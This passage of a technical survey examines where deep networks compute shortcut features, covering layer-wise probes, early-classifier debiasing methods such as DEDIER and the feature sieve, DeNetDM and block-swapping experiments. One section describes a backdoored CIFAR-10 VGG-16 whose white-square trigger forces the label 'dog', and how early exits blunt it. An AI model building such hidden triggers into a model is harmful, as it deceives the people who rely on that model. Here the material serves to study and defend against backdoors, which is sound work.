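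Real chest drains may behave more like the squares. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained 17 linear probes on the frozen ResNet-50 inside MedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. The probes were trained to detect pneumothorax in the NIH data, and both pneumothorax and an enlarged heart in a second collection. Patterns of confidence consistent with drains appeared in later layers than those consistent with scanner noise.

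This conflicts with Murali and colleagues' view that drains partly caused the early peaks in their network. The two studies differ in the network, the probe and the quantity measured, and either group could have misattributed a pattern, since neither removed the drains from the images to see what changed. Networks may also use drains at more than one depth. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shortcut learning is spread throughout a network.

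## Can early-layer classifiers expose and reduce shortcut reliance?

Detecting a shortcut through prediction depth usually takes a second network, trained on data without the shortcut. An internal classifier on an early layer might find the affected pictures within a single network. If the background is easy to read at that layer and the bird isn't, the classifier will rely on the background and misclassify pictures where the two conflict, such as landbirds over water. Its mistakes would then identify those pictures without anyone having to label the backgrounds, and training could give them more weight.

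### Mistakes in an early layer

Tiwari and colleagues turned this idea into a training method called DEDIER, short for "Debiased Distillation using Early Readouts". In distillation, a small network (the student) learns to reproduce the class probabilities of a larger one (the teacher). For pictures, the student was a ResNet-18 and the teacher a ResNet-50. Each epoch has four steps:

1. The student trains for one pass through the data, with a weight on each picture's loss. All the weights start at 1.
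2. An internal classifier, made of one extra block attached to an early stage of the student, trains for one pass to predict the correct labels.
3. The internal classifier labels every training picture.
4. Pictures that it gets right have a weight of 1 in the next epoch, and pictures that it gets wrong have a larger weight.

The size of the larger weight depends on the confidence margin m, which is the classifier's highest class probability minus its second highest. The formula is

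w = e^(β·m^α),

where α and β are settings that the experimenters choose. Take α = 0.1 and β = 4. If the classifier wrongly gives "waterbird" 90% and "landbird" 10%, the margin is 0.8. Then 0.8^0.1 is about 0.978, four times that is 3.91, and the weight is about 50. If it gives them 55% and 45%, the margin is 0.1 and the weight is about 24. The weight can't exceed e⁴, or about 55.

The weights multiply only the distillation loss, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Tiwari and colleagues dropped the usual loss on the correct labels, so the labels affect the student only through these weights.

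Their evidence that early mistakes are informative comes from the ResNet-18 whose early probes misclassified nearly all the conflicting Waterbirds pictures after one epoch. They saw the same pattern on CelebA, where the task is to classify hair as blond or not and the shortcut is gender, because very few of the blond people are men. The early probes were also more confident in their mistakes on conflicting pictures than in their other mistakes.

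However, only 10% to 20% of the pictures that the early classifier got wrong were conflicting examples. Waterbirds has 240 conflicting examples among its 4,795 training pictures, so at this rate, a classifier that caught all of them would flag 1,200 to 2,400 pictures, most of them by mistake.

The right pictures still get higher weights on average. In the Waterbirds training set, the two conflicting groups, with 56 and 184 pictures, had average weights of about 49 and 39, compared with about 3 and 11 for the two larger groups. The conflicting groups make up 5% of the pictures but, by these averages, about 31% of the total weight.

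Tiwari and colleagues introduced the confidence margin to make up for the many false alarms, but their tests suggest it makes little difference on Waterbirds. The table shows the weights the formula gives with β = 4 and the worst-group accuracy they measured at each value of α.

| α | Weight at margin 0.1 | Weight at margin 0.8 | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 54 | 90.3% |
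| 0.05 | 35 | 52 | 90.3% |
| 0.1 | 24 | 50 | 88.9% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 46 | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 36 | 89.5% |

At α = 0.01, nearly every mistake gets the same weight, and the result is as good as at the chosen value, α = 0.05. The benefit comes from knowing which pictures the early classifier gets wrong, and the classifier's confidence adds little.

### How much the early classifier contributes

The main competing method is DeTT, which Lee and Lee (2023) introduced in *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer*. DeTT copies the teacher's last layer into the student and trains the student's other layers to match the teacher's activations just before that layer. It also uses mistakes to find likely conflicting examples, but it looks for them in the final answers of a separate small network and multiplies the weight of each misclassified example by 50.

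The table compares worst-group accuracy for students of the same size. Just Train Twice trains a network, then trains a new one with more weight on the pictures the first got wrong. Group DRO minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss, so it needs a group label for every training picture.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 33.8% | 44.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 80.5% | 77.8% |
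| Group DRO | 81.1% | 86.4% |
| Plain distillation | 84.9% | 84.4% |
| DeTT | 87.5 ± 1.25% | 89.5 ± 0.71% |
| DEDIER | 89.8 ± 0.47% | 89.6 ± 1.67% |
| Teacher (larger network) | 91.4% | 90.0% |

DEDIER beats DeTT by 2.3 points on Waterbirds but shows no clear gain on CelebA, where the 0.1-point difference is far smaller than the variation between runs. The Waterbirds comparison may slightly favour DEDIER because the DeTT figures match those Lee and Lee published, and their teacher had a worst-group accuracy of 90.8% rather than 91.4%.

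Most of DEDIER's improvement over ordinary training comes from the teacher. Plain distillation, without example weights or an early classifier, achieves about nine tenths of the total gain on both datasets. Tiwari and colleagues trained the teacher with Group DRO, which required background labels. Lee and Lee show how much such a teacher can pass on by itself. They trained a student to match a Waterbirds teacher's activations on ImageNet photographs, and the student reached 82.1% accuracy on its worst Waterbirds group.

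Lee and Lee also ran the closest available test of what reading from an early layer adds. They used plain distillation but gave extra weight to pictures that a separate network got wrong at its final layer. This method's worst-group accuracy was 86.3 ± 1.23% on Waterbirds and 89.1 ± 2.17% on CelebA. DEDIER is 3.5 points better on Waterbirds and about the same on CelebA. When Tiwari and colleagues moved DEDIER's classifier to later stages on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy tended to fall, which also suggests that mistakes at early layers are more useful on that dataset.

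DEDIER needs group labels for tuning, too. Tiwari and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set to choose α, β, the learning rate, the weight decay, the network stage to read from and the stopping epoch. This is common practice, and DeTT also relies on labelled validation examples. Lee and Lee found that with a multiplier of 5 instead of 50, DeTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 76.6%, below plain distillation. Without some labelled examples, it would be hard to know whether the extra weight was helping.

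### Erasing what an early classifier can read

The feature sieve uses an early classifier to change the early layers themselves, whereas DEDIER uses one only to choose which pictures to emphasise. In *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, Tiwari and Shenoy (2023) attach an auxiliary network to an intermediate stage and train it to predict the label, without letting this training affect the main network. At regular intervals, they freeze the auxiliary network and update only the layers below it, so that its prediction moves towards equal probability for every class. The main network keeps training on the labels, and its upper layers have to use other cues.

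The loss for the erasing step is the cross-entropy between the auxiliary prediction and equal probabilities. With two classes it is −½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p), where p is the probability the auxiliary network gives to one class. The loss is about 1.20 when the auxiliary network gives 90% to one class, and it is lowest, at about 0.69, when the network gives 50% to each. The early layers therefore lower the loss by removing whatever the auxiliary network was using, without anyone having to identify it.

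Training with the sieve helped far more on one artificial dataset than on another. In the first, the digit 0 is always red and the digit 1 always green during training. When the colours were randomised at test time, an ordinary network was right 57.0% of the time and one trained with the sieve 99.5%. In the second, each picture pairs a digit with a car or a truck. When the digits were randomised, the sieve raised accuracy only from 58.1% to 62.4%, where guessing gives 50%. Linear probes showed that the vehicle had become easier to identify from the upper layers, but the network still made little use of it in its answers.

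The gains on photographs were larger. All of these networks were ResNet-18s, which have four stages. Tiwari and Shenoy used a validation set to choose whether to place the auxiliary network at the end of the first, second or third stage.

| Test | Ordinary training | Feature sieve | Position chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAR: human activities on unfamiliar backgrounds | 35.3% | 65.8% | Stage 2 |
| CelebA: conflicting examples | 52.5% | 88.0% | Stage 2 |
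| NICO: animals, partly in new settings | 75.9% | 86.2% | Stage 1 |
| ImageNet-A: pictures that mislead ImageNet classifiers | 24.9% | 40.0% | Stage 3 |

The sieve's advantage over rival methods was smaller. The best comparable alternatives reached 64.4% on BAR and 87.2% on CelebA's conflicting examples, both within the sieve's variation between runs. The advantage was clearer on ImageNet-A, where the best alternative reached 36.0%. On NICO, a method that searches for a better architecture outperformed the sieve, reaching 88.7%.

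The positions chosen for the auxiliary networks don't support the idea that shortcuts are always found near the input. ImageNet-A is meant to test reliance on colour and texture, yet the best position for it was the latest one available. The auxiliary networks weren't always shallow. The one for ImageNet-A had four blocks on top of the six below it, making ten in total, while the whole ResNet-18 has eight. Tiwari and Shenoy warn that simple features, spurious features and features from early layers are not always the same, and that a simple feature may be the best one to use.

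Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) had already applied both techniques to BERT, a language model, in *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*. They attached a classifier to the third of BERT's twelve layers and trained the two together to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which models often do by spotting shared words. If the early classifier gave the correct answer a probability p above 0.8, the example's weight in training the main model fell to 1 − p, so a probability of 95% gave a weight of 0.05. They also added noise to the words that the early classifier relied on most.

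Accuracy on a test set where the word-matching shortcut fails rose from 62.4% to 71.2%, while accuracy on ordinary examples fell from 84.5% to 83.2%. Without the weights, accuracy on this harder set was only 62.8%, so most of the benefit depended on them. Ghaddar and colleagues tuned the method on the harder test sets, which they acknowledge isn't ideal.

### Overconfident layers and specialist teachers

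Boland and colleagues looked for shortcuts in medical images by measuring how confident each layer's probe was. Planted noise made the earliest probes overconfident, while planted squares had this effect mainly in later layers. Their 2025 study used this signal to prevent shortcut reliance.

They first trained a teacher on a fifth of the data, kept free of the shortcut. The student trained on the other four fifths, where the shortcut accompanied the disease. At each epoch, they refitted the student's probes with the rest of the network frozen, then trained the student both to predict the labels and to bring the probabilities from its probes and final output close to the teacher's. The teacher thus limits how sure the student can be at each depth.

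The table shows how much the students relied on the shortcut in CheXpert chest X-rays when it was perfectly predictive in training. Each figure is the gap in detection rates used in the previous section, so lower is better.

| Training | Noise | Square, fixed position | Square, random position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.991 |
| Teacher, final output only | 0.831 | 0.662 | 0.424 |
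| Teacher, final output and 5 other layers | 0.377 | 0.079 | 0.032 |
| Teacher, final output and 17 other layers | 0.272 | 0.083 | 0.028 |
| No teacher, probes pushed towards 50% | 0.351 | 0.109 | 0.140 |
| Ordinary, on data without the shortcut | 0.131 | 0.020 | 0.015 |

Matching the intermediate layers helped much more than matching the final output alone, and five layers did about as well as seventeen. These results don't show which layers matter, because Boland and colleagues drew the five layers at random each epoch, separately for the student and the teacher. An early student layer could therefore be paired with a much later teacher layer. Adding layers also adds terms to the loss, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger overall penalty for differing from the teacher.

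Pushing every probe towards 50% without a teacher, which resembles the sieve's erasing step, also removed much of the shortcut reliance, but it made the network worse at recognising the disease. The AUC for the fixed square was 0.677, compared with 0.747 with the specialist teacher. It is easy to make an early layer less confident, but the teacher also provides information about the disease.

The method needs clean data for the teacher, though not a lot of it. For skin lesions, a teacher trained on only 56 images still considerably reduced the student's reliance on shortcuts. But the student's results were noticeably worse when noise or a fixed square appeared in just 5% of the teacher's diseased images and in none of the healthy ones. A randomly placed square did little harm even at 15%.

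Overconfidence was a weaker signal in DenseNet-121 than in ResNet-18. Boland and colleagues had decided when to stop training using a validation set in which the shortcut was equally common in both classes. They suggest that this choice and the network's larger capacity kept DenseNet-121 from becoming fully dependent on the shortcut. The signal was much stronger when the validation set contained the same shortcut as the training set.

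Their own accuracy figures fit this explanation poorly. On CheXpert images where the shortcut no longer predicted the disease, the ordinary DenseNet-121 had an AUC of 0.50 to 0.53, close to guessing and no better than ResNet-18. If these were the same networks that were probed, DenseNet-121 relied heavily on the shortcut even though its probes were only mildly overconfident. Mild overconfidence in the probes would then be poor evidence that a large network doesn't rely on shortcuts.

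### Does a successful repair locate the shortcut?

An early classifier can identify conflicting examples even if the network computes its shortcut-based answer much later. Like the neighbour vote on the cows and birds, it learns from pictures in which the background predicts the label, so it will tend to use the background whether or not the layers above it do. In Tiwari and colleagues' training curves for DEDIER on Waterbirds, the early classifier kept misclassifying the conflicting groups throughout training, though with falling confidence, while the student's final error rates became nearly equal across groups.

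DEDIER also trains the whole network rather than repairing a particular layer, because its weights change the loss at the output. The sieve is more local and removes information from the activations at a chosen stage. But the upper layers receive only what passes through that stage, so removing a cue there stops them from using it, wherever the network would have combined it into an answer. Success at stage 2 shows that the cue was present there, as it already was in the pixels.

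Other methods find the same conflicting pictures without looking at early layers. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) applies a fixed change to every training picture after training has finished. The network's answers flip far more often on conflicting pictures, which Kumar attributes to the network fitting them one by one instead of with a shared rule. Giving these pictures more influence in training raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using true group labels.

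According to the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), briefly retraining only the last layer on unbiased data can also remove or at least reduce the bias, because it changes how much weight the network gives to features it already has. A successful repair therefore doesn't show where the shortcut is, since this result would place it in the last layer and the sieve's results would place it in earlier layers. Experiments that freeze or retrain chosen layers are better suited to locating it.

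Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that a network can discard important features before its last layer. They retrained a classifier on selected features from all the layers and improved worst-group accuracy on several standard datasets. An early layer can therefore be good for recovering the core feature, even though an early classifier trained on biased data would use the shortcut.

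A network can still encode a shortcut after its worst-group accuracy improves. The 2021 paper *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* examined methods that, like Ghaddar and colleagues', use a weaker model of the bias to correct a main model. It found that the bias became easier to extract from the corrected models.

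## Are shortcuts always computed in the early layers?

Most of the shortcuts discussed so far have been simple marks or backgrounds, but a shortcut can also be harder to compute than the core feature. On CelebA, the core feature is hair colour and the shortcut is gender. Hair colour can almost be read off the pixels, while telling men from women takes information from the whole face. Networks still learn this shortcut, but the first few layers of a ResNet seem unlikely to be able to recognise gender, so it is doubtful that networks compute all their shortcuts early.

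### Encoding the shortcut and forgetting the core feature

*Measuring the Layer-Wise Impact of Image Shortcuts on Deep Model Features* introduced an experiment that locates shortcut learning within a network by changing the data some layers receive during training. A larger follow-up by the same researchers applied it to CIFAR-10, Waterbirds and CelebA, using four kinds of network.

In one study, researchers train two copies of a network, one on clean data and one on skewed data in which a shortcut correlates with the label. The copy trained on skewed data makes more errors on clean test images, and the difference between the two error rates measures the damage. The researchers then build hybrids by taking some blocks from one copy and training the remaining blocks on the other kind of data.

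Suppose you divide a network into a feature extractor (every layer except the last) and a classifier (the last layer). One hybrid takes its extractor from the clean copy and trains its classifier on skewed data. If the damage disappears, the extractor must be where the skewed copy picked up the shortcut, which the researchers call encoding. The opposite hybrid takes its extractor from the skewed copy and trains its classifier on clean data. Any damage that remains comes from an extractor that no longer passes on the core feature properly, which they call forgetting. With E for the error rate on clean test pictures, the extractor's two shares are

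encoding = (E_skewed − E_hybrid) / (E_skewed − E_clean),

forgetting = (E_hybrid − E_clean) / (E_skewed − E_clean).

The two formulas use different hybrids. For a pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 pictures with a watermark (a handwritten digit laid over the picture), the clean copy got 4.3% of the clean test pictures wrong and the skewed copy 25.3%, so the damage was 21 points. The extractor's encoding share was about 100%, meaning that a classifier trained on skewed data did little or no harm when it used the clean copy's features. The extractor's forgetting share was about 24%, and the classifier's was the other 76%. This implies an error rate of about 9.4% for the opposite hybrid, which combines the skewed copy's extractor with a classifier trained on clean data.

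A second test set, in which the watermark always matched the label, supports the encoding result. The skewed copy had an error rate of only 0.3% because it used the watermark. The hybrid with the clean extractor had an error rate of 4.2%, the same as the clean copy, so its classifier had not learned to use the watermark.

### Which block encodes which shortcut

The researchers divided each network into six blocks, numbered from 0 (the first layer) to 5 (the last). They switched blocks over one at a time, starting from the input, and recorded how much each addition raised the encoding or forgetting share. The table gives results for two pretrained networks, ResNet-18 and DeiT-Ti (a small vision transformer).

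| Shortcut | Network | Encoding, blocks 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 (%) | Forgetting in block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark (CIFAR-10) | DeiT-Ti | 1 / 40 / 40 / 15 / 4 / 0 | 81% |
| Watermark (CIFAR-10) | ResNet-18 | 2 / 11 / 26 / 46 / 16 / 0 | 76% |
| Background (Waterbirds) | DeiT-Ti | 1 / 19 / 30 / 25 / 25 / 0 | 69% |
| Background (Waterbirds) | ResNet-18 | 7 / 12 / 19 / 27 / 35 / 0 | 67% |
| Gender (CelebA) | DeiT-Ti | 2 / 5 / 9 / 19 / 59 / 7 | 85% |
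| Gender (CelebA) | ResNet-18 | 1 / −3 / 9 / 23 / 65 / 6 | 80% |

DeiT-Ti does most of its encoding of the watermark in blocks 1 and 2, while ResNet-18 does the largest part in block 3. A transformer can combine information from the whole picture starting in its first layer, which may help it recognise a handwritten digit sooner. All four kinds of network encode the gender shortcut late, with 59% to 65% of the encoding in block 4. Together, the dataset and the type of network explain about 84% of the variation in where encoding happens, so the location depends on both the shortcut and the network.

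The Waterbirds background looks like an easy cue, but the ResNet-18 encodes it across most of the network, with about 63% of the encoding in blocks 3 and 4. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the early layers detect water and the answer follows immediately.

But a low encoding share doesn't mean the shortcut is missing from a block. When blocks 0 to 2 of the watermark ResNet-18 came from the clean copy and only the later blocks were trained on skewed data, the network's error rate was just 0.4% on pictures where the watermark always matched the label. The clean early blocks must have passed the watermark on, although their training didn't reward this. Encoding shares therefore show where training on skewed data changes the result, which can be several blocks after the first one where a probe could detect the cue.

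Pretraining probably lowers the early shares too, because the first layers already detect colours and edges before training on the shortcut data begins. When the researchers trained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds from scratch, the first layer's share of the encoding rose from 7% to 17%. For the watermark, though, training from scratch moved the encoding later, and block 4's share rose from 16% to 33%.

The blocks also depend on one another. In a VGG-11 trained on CelebA, the clean copy made 6.0% errors and the skewed copy 21.3%. When the researchers took only block 4 from the clean copy and trained the rest on skewed data, the error rate rose to 32.5%, which gives block 4 an encoding share of (21.3 − 32.5) / (21.3 − 6.0), or −73%. They suggest that the clean block was poorly suited to carrying the shortcut, so the other blocks mixed the shortcut with the core feature, corrupting the core feature.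 A method that tries to remove a shortcut by repairing a single layer could make such a network worse.

As a check, they tried to repair skewed networks by changing the training settings of one or two blocks at a time. The encoding and forgetting shares helped predict how well a repair worked when it changed a block's learning rate or froze the other blocks, but not when it changed the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Even in the best case, the shares and the block's position explained only about half of the variation in success.

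### Forgetting and the last layer

Across the four networks and three datasets, 67% to 88% of the forgetting occurs in the last layer. "Forgetting" is a slightly misleading name, because the last layer mostly gives too little weight to a core feature that is still present in its input. Pairing the skewed extractor with a classifier trained on clean data removes most of the damage, which shows this directly.

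That hybrid closely resembles last-layer retraining, which refits only the last layer on data where the shortcut doesn't predict the label. Judging by the forgetting shares, this retraining should lower the pretrained ResNet-18's error rate on clean Waterbirds pictures from 18.2% to about 7.5%, compared with 2.1% for a network that never saw the shortcut. On CelebA, the error rate should fall from 19.4% to about 8.6%, compared with 5.9%.

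The remaining errors come from core features that the earlier blocks had already weakened. In the Waterbirds network, block 4 alone accounts for 29% of the forgetting. This supports Hameed and colleagues' argument that a repair should sometimes use features from layers before the last one.

Training also affects where forgetting happens more than where encoding happens. How often the shortcut occurs and the choice of optimiser together explain 57% of the variation in forgetting among the pretrained networks, but they matter very little for encoding.

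Some evidence from networks that give up a shortcut during training also points to the last layer. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) tracked the size of each layer's weights under a moderate penalty on large weights. The last layer shrank earlier and further than the first filter layer, falling 45% from its peak compared with 31%. The paper argues that the last layer abandons the shortcut first, which changes the training signal that reaches the layers below. Weight size is an indirect measure, because a layer's weights can shrink while it keeps using the same features.

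In language models, too, a simple cue can be associated with problems in the deep layers. Singh (2026) tested Llama and Gemma on a film-review task in which capital letters gave away the answer. When the shortcut was present in 99% of the training examples, Llama's accuracy on reviews without it fell from 93.2% to 49.0%, no better than guessing, and Gemma's fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. The drop was larger when the models' deep-layer representations, measured with probes, were more entangled. Training against this entanglement helped with capital letters, but hardly at all with another shortcut, a speaker's name before the text, whose representation was already almost separate. Capital letters are visible in the input, so the entanglement in deep layers is better evidence of how the models used the cue than of where they detected it.

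### Two white patches

Two experiments with small white patches on small pictures seem to give opposite results. In Murali and colleagues' KMNIST experiment, a VGG-16 settled its answers at about layer 1. Kaya and colleagues studied a CIFAR-10 VGG-16 with a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker builds in during training. The backdoor was meant to make the network answer "dog" whenever a white square appeared in the bottom right corner.

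The backdoored network classified 92% of ordinary pictures correctly. It labeled 98% of pictures with the square "dog" and got only 12% right, slightly more than the 10% of CIFAR-10 pictures that show dogs. Kaya and colleagues then attached their six internal classifiers to the frozen network and measured each one's accuracy on pictures with the square.

| Classifier | Share of full cost | Correct despite the square |
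|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 87% |
| 5 | 75% | 76% |
| 6 | 90% | 38% |
| Final | 100% | 12% |

The square had almost no effect on the answers before the fourth classifier, but it changed most of them in the last part of the network. Exiting early therefore avoids much of the attack's effect. When Kaya and colleagues took each answer from the first classifier that was at least 80% confident, accuracy on pictures with the square rose from 12% to 84%, and the share classified as dogs fell from 98% to 17%.

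Both experiments used a 16-layer VGG, so the general type of network can't explain why this patch acts so much later than the one on KMNIST. One difference is that the networks had to learn different things. Every KMNIST training picture had a patch that gave away its class, so the network could ignore the characters, and it did. The backdoored network also had to classify ordinary pictures correctly, so it had to recognise objects and let the square override them. The square can only override an object where the network combines information about both, which may be in the late layers, where the features that distinguish a dog from a truck form.

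The difference could also come from the probes. Murali and colleagues' neighbour vote uses training pictures that carry the patch, so it can match pictures by their patches from the first layer on. Kaya and colleagues don't say whether the pictures they used to train the internal classifiers included the square. If they didn't, the fourth classifier could not have learned that the square means "dog". It would classify pictures by the object and be right 87% of the time, even if the square was easy to detect in that layer. The fall in accuracy at later classifiers would then show where the network itself turns the square into something resembling a dog.

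If the training pictures did include the square, the result is more surprising. The internal classifiers reduce the activations to a grid of at most 4 by 4 positions, which still keeps the bottom right corner separate. A bright square that always appears there should be easy for a linear classifier to use. Training the internal classifiers once with the square and once without it would show which explanation is right.

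The number of classes involved might matter too. *Measuring the Layer-Wise Impact of Image Shortcuts on Deep Model Features* tested patch-like shortcuts in filter networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Shortcuts that affected only one class had more impact on deeper layers than those that affected several. This fits the difference in depth between the backdoor, which has one target class, and the KMNIST patches, which marked all ten. But shortcuts that marked every picture of a class, as the KMNIST patches did, also had more impact on deeper layers, so the results don't give a clear prediction here.

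A similar problem affects Boland and colleagues' finding that faint noise made the earliest probes overconfident, while small squares did so mainly in later layers. They suggest that noise consists of low-level features that need little processing. However, their probes average each channel over the whole picture. This dilutes the effect of a small square, which changes activations at only a few positions, more than the effect of noise, which changes them everywhere. An early layer might therefore represent the square clearly even if the probe can't detect it. Probes that keep some information about position, as Kaya and colleagues' do, would allow a fairer comparison.

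### When the deeper network learns the shortcut

Another way to study depth is to compare whole networks with different numbers of layers. In *DeNetDM*, Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues (2024) train a deep network and a shallow one together, and the deep one learns the shortcut while the shallow one learns the core feature. One sentence in the paper's related work section reverses these roles, but its theory, method and measurements are all consistent with the roles described here.

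Their explanation relies on effective rank, a measure of how many independent directions matter in a set of data. You take the singular values of the data matrix, which measure its extent along each direction, and scale them to sum to 1. The effective rank is e raised to the entropy of the scaled values. If four directions matter equally, each scaled value is 0.25 and the effective rank is 4. If one value is 0.97 and the other three are 0.01 each, it is only about 1.2.

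They argue that shortcuts tend to have a lower rank than core features. In Colored MNIST, where each digit usually has its own colour, describing a colour takes much less information than describing the shape of a handwritten digit. They also prove that pictures whose shortcut agrees with the label have a lower rank than pictures whose shortcut conflicts with it, provided that the core feature has the same distribution in both groups. For example, if nearly every 3 is green, colour adds almost no variation among the 3s.

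Their main theorem gives the probability that a feature of rank r survives to depth d. It is at most proportional to

ρ_d · r^(−d),

where ρ_d is the effective rank of the network's activations at that depth. Suppose the shortcut has rank 2 and the core feature has rank 4. At depth 3, r^(−d) is 1/8 for the shortcut and 1/64 for the core feature, a ratio of 8. At depth 5, the values are 1/32 and 1/1,024, and the ratio is 32. Going deeper makes both features less likely to survive, but the core feature suffers more.

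The theorem is weaker than this example suggests, because an upper limit on two probabilities doesn't determine their ratio. It also assumes that both features predict the label equally well. In Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, the shortcut points to the wrong label in some training pictures, so the core feature is the better predictor.

Measurements on small dense networks matched the theory more closely than the proof guarantees. Before training, both colour and digit were harder for probes to read from deeper networks, and the difficulty grew faster with depth for the digit. Early in training, colour became much easier to read in every network. At that stage, the digit was easier to read from a 3-layer network than from a 5-layer one.

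To separate the two features, Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues add the outputs of the deep and shallow networks and pass the sum to a shared classifier:

p = softmax(f(φ_deep(x) + φ_shallow(x))).

The two networks can learn different features because only their combined answer has to be right. The deep one quickly becomes good at using the shortcut, so the shallow one has to handle the conflicting pictures, where only the core feature helps. If both networks have the same depth, which one learns the shortcut is unpredictable.

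A shallow network may be too simple to learn the core feature well, so the method trains a third network of the desired size. This network learns to copy the shallow network's predictions while training alongside the frozen deep network, which pushes it towards information the deep network lacks. On Colored MNIST with 1% conflicting training pictures, this raised accuracy on a test set where colour no longer predicted the digit from 50.3% to 85.2%. On CelebA, accuracy on a group of conflicting examples rose from 47.0% to 81.0%. The method doesn't need shortcut labels for the training pictures, but like several earlier repairs, it used a small labelled validation set for tuning.

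These results can be reconciled with DEDIER, in which a classifier on an early layer relies on the shortcut, because the two methods train differently. DEDIER's classifier is trained by itself on the correct labels, so it uses whichever feature is easiest to read. DeNetDM's shallow network is trained alongside a deep network that already uses the shortcut. A shallow network trained by itself would probably use the shortcut too, since colour also became readable quickly in the 3-layer network.

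A deep network can prefer shortcuts without computing them in its last layers. Colour can be readable from the first layer and remain so through the last, while the network loses information about the digit along the way. That would match the order in the hybrid experiments, where networks encode the shortcut before they lose information about the core feature. But under DeNetDM's theory, the core feature should fade steadily through the layers, whereas the hybrid experiments suggest that most of it reaches the last layer, which then gives it too little weight.

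## Is a feature learned early in training also computed in fewer layers?

Learning a shortcut in the first training steps is different from computing it in the first layers. If each implied the other, you could find shortcuts by watching a network's shallow layers for an epoch or two, which takes far less computation than training several networks to the end. The two tend to go together for ordinary pictures, but there is much less evidence that this holds for any particular shortcut.

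### Iteration learned

Iteration learned is the training step after which a network's answer to a picture stops changing. Baldock and colleagues define it the way they define prediction depth, with training steps in place of layers. Suppose you check the network's answer to the mallard on the lake every 500 steps. It answers "landbird" at the start, "waterbird" at step 500, "landbird" at step 1,000 and "waterbird" from step 1,500 to the end of training. The iteration learned is about 1,500, not 500, because the answer changed again at step 1,000. If the network's answer never changes from the one it gives with its random starting weights, the iteration learned is 0.

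Iteration learned is measured from one network's output at many points in training, while prediction depth is measured from many layers of one trained network. To compare networks, Baldock and colleagues rescale the training steps so that 1 is the point by which a network has learned 95% of the pictures.

They recorded prediction depth and iteration learned whenever one of their 250 VGG16s per dataset classified a picture it hadn't trained on. On all four datasets, pictures with a greater prediction depth were learned later in training on average, and the other two architectures gave consistent results. On Fashion-MNIST, the pattern comes from a minority of the pictures, because the predictions for most of them were already settled at the input.

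Baldock and colleagues also gave 40% of CIFAR-10's training pictures fixed random labels and trained VGG16s on the result. Early in training, the network classifies a picture of a frog falsely labelled "truck" as a frog, and only later does it memorise the false label. In the trained network, neighbour votes follow the same order across layers, favouring "frog" in the early layers and "truck" in the late ones. A plot of accuracy against training steps therefore looks much like a plot of accuracy against layers.

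The resemblance is visual, and the neighbour vote probably accounts for part of it. If the random labels fall evenly on the ten classes, about 64% of the real frogs still carry the label "frog", so a vote among frogs gives "frog" with or without training. The late layers are more informative, because the vote can turn to "truck" there only if training has moved this picture away from the frogs.

The correlation may arise because early layers settle before deeper ones. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) reports that neurons in AlexNet's early layers nearly stopped changing their responses after two epochs, while deeper layers kept changing for longer. A picture that needs only the early layers could then get its final answer earlier in training. However, the same network began to separate broad groups of classes, such as natural objects, after its first epoch.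 Colour and texture may be enough for that separation, but it could also take many layers.

### Watching early layers in early epochs

Murali and colleagues base their method for detecting shortcuts on the premises that a shortcut does harm only if it is easier than the core feature, that early layers learn easy features, and that networks learn easy features early in training. They conclude that monitoring what the early layers learn early in training can reveal harmful shortcuts. But "easy" means few layers in the second premise and few training steps in the third, and they test both together by plotting prediction depth in the first epochs.

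In the network for collapsed lungs, all three peaks in prediction depth were visible after one epoch. The peaks at layers 4 and 40 stayed about the same height for the rest of training, while the peak at layer 88 grew. In the other datasets with shortcuts, a high peak in an early layer was visible by the second epoch.

These plots are biased towards shallow layers, because a near-even neighbour vote at any of the last three layers leaves a picture's depth undefined. Early in training the late layers are still changing, so hard pictures tend to have near-even votes there and drop out of the plot. They reappear later, mostly at layer 88. Murali and colleagues see this as an advantage, since the pictures that settle in shallow layers show up first. But easy pictures would also show up first in a network without a shortcut.

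The pictures in a peak may change even if its height stays constant. In these plots, prediction depth depends on whether the probes agree with one another at a given epoch, so the network's answer for a picture at layer 4 after one epoch may change by the end of training. Recording each picture's iteration learned would show how often this happens.

The peak at layer 88 after the first epoch is evidence against inferring a feature's depth from how early the network learns it. By then the network had settled on an answer for some pictures, but it needed 88 of its 121 layers to reach it.

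Part of the evidence for DEDIER, the method that gives more weight to an early classifier's mistakes, also comes from early layers after a single epoch. Tiwari and colleagues probed the deeper layers at the same point and found that the network had already learned something about birds, but that this was readable only in the deeper layers.

### Evidence about learning order alone

Some studies show that networks learn shortcuts first but don't show which layers compute them. *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (2021) compares language-understanding models after one epoch with the same models fully trained. An example that the two versions label differently scores 0 and counts as hard. If the labels match, the score is the cosine similarity between two lists, one for each version, of how much each word is estimated to contribute to the answer. The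 similarity is 1 when the proportions are identical. For example, if two words contribute 0.9 and 0.1 after one epoch but 0.2 and 0.8 at the end, the similarity is about 0.35.

They treat a high score as a sign of a shortcut, but a model that learned a legitimate cue in its first epoch and kept using it would also score highly. The score compares only the contributions of the input words, so it gives no information about the layers that link those words to the label.

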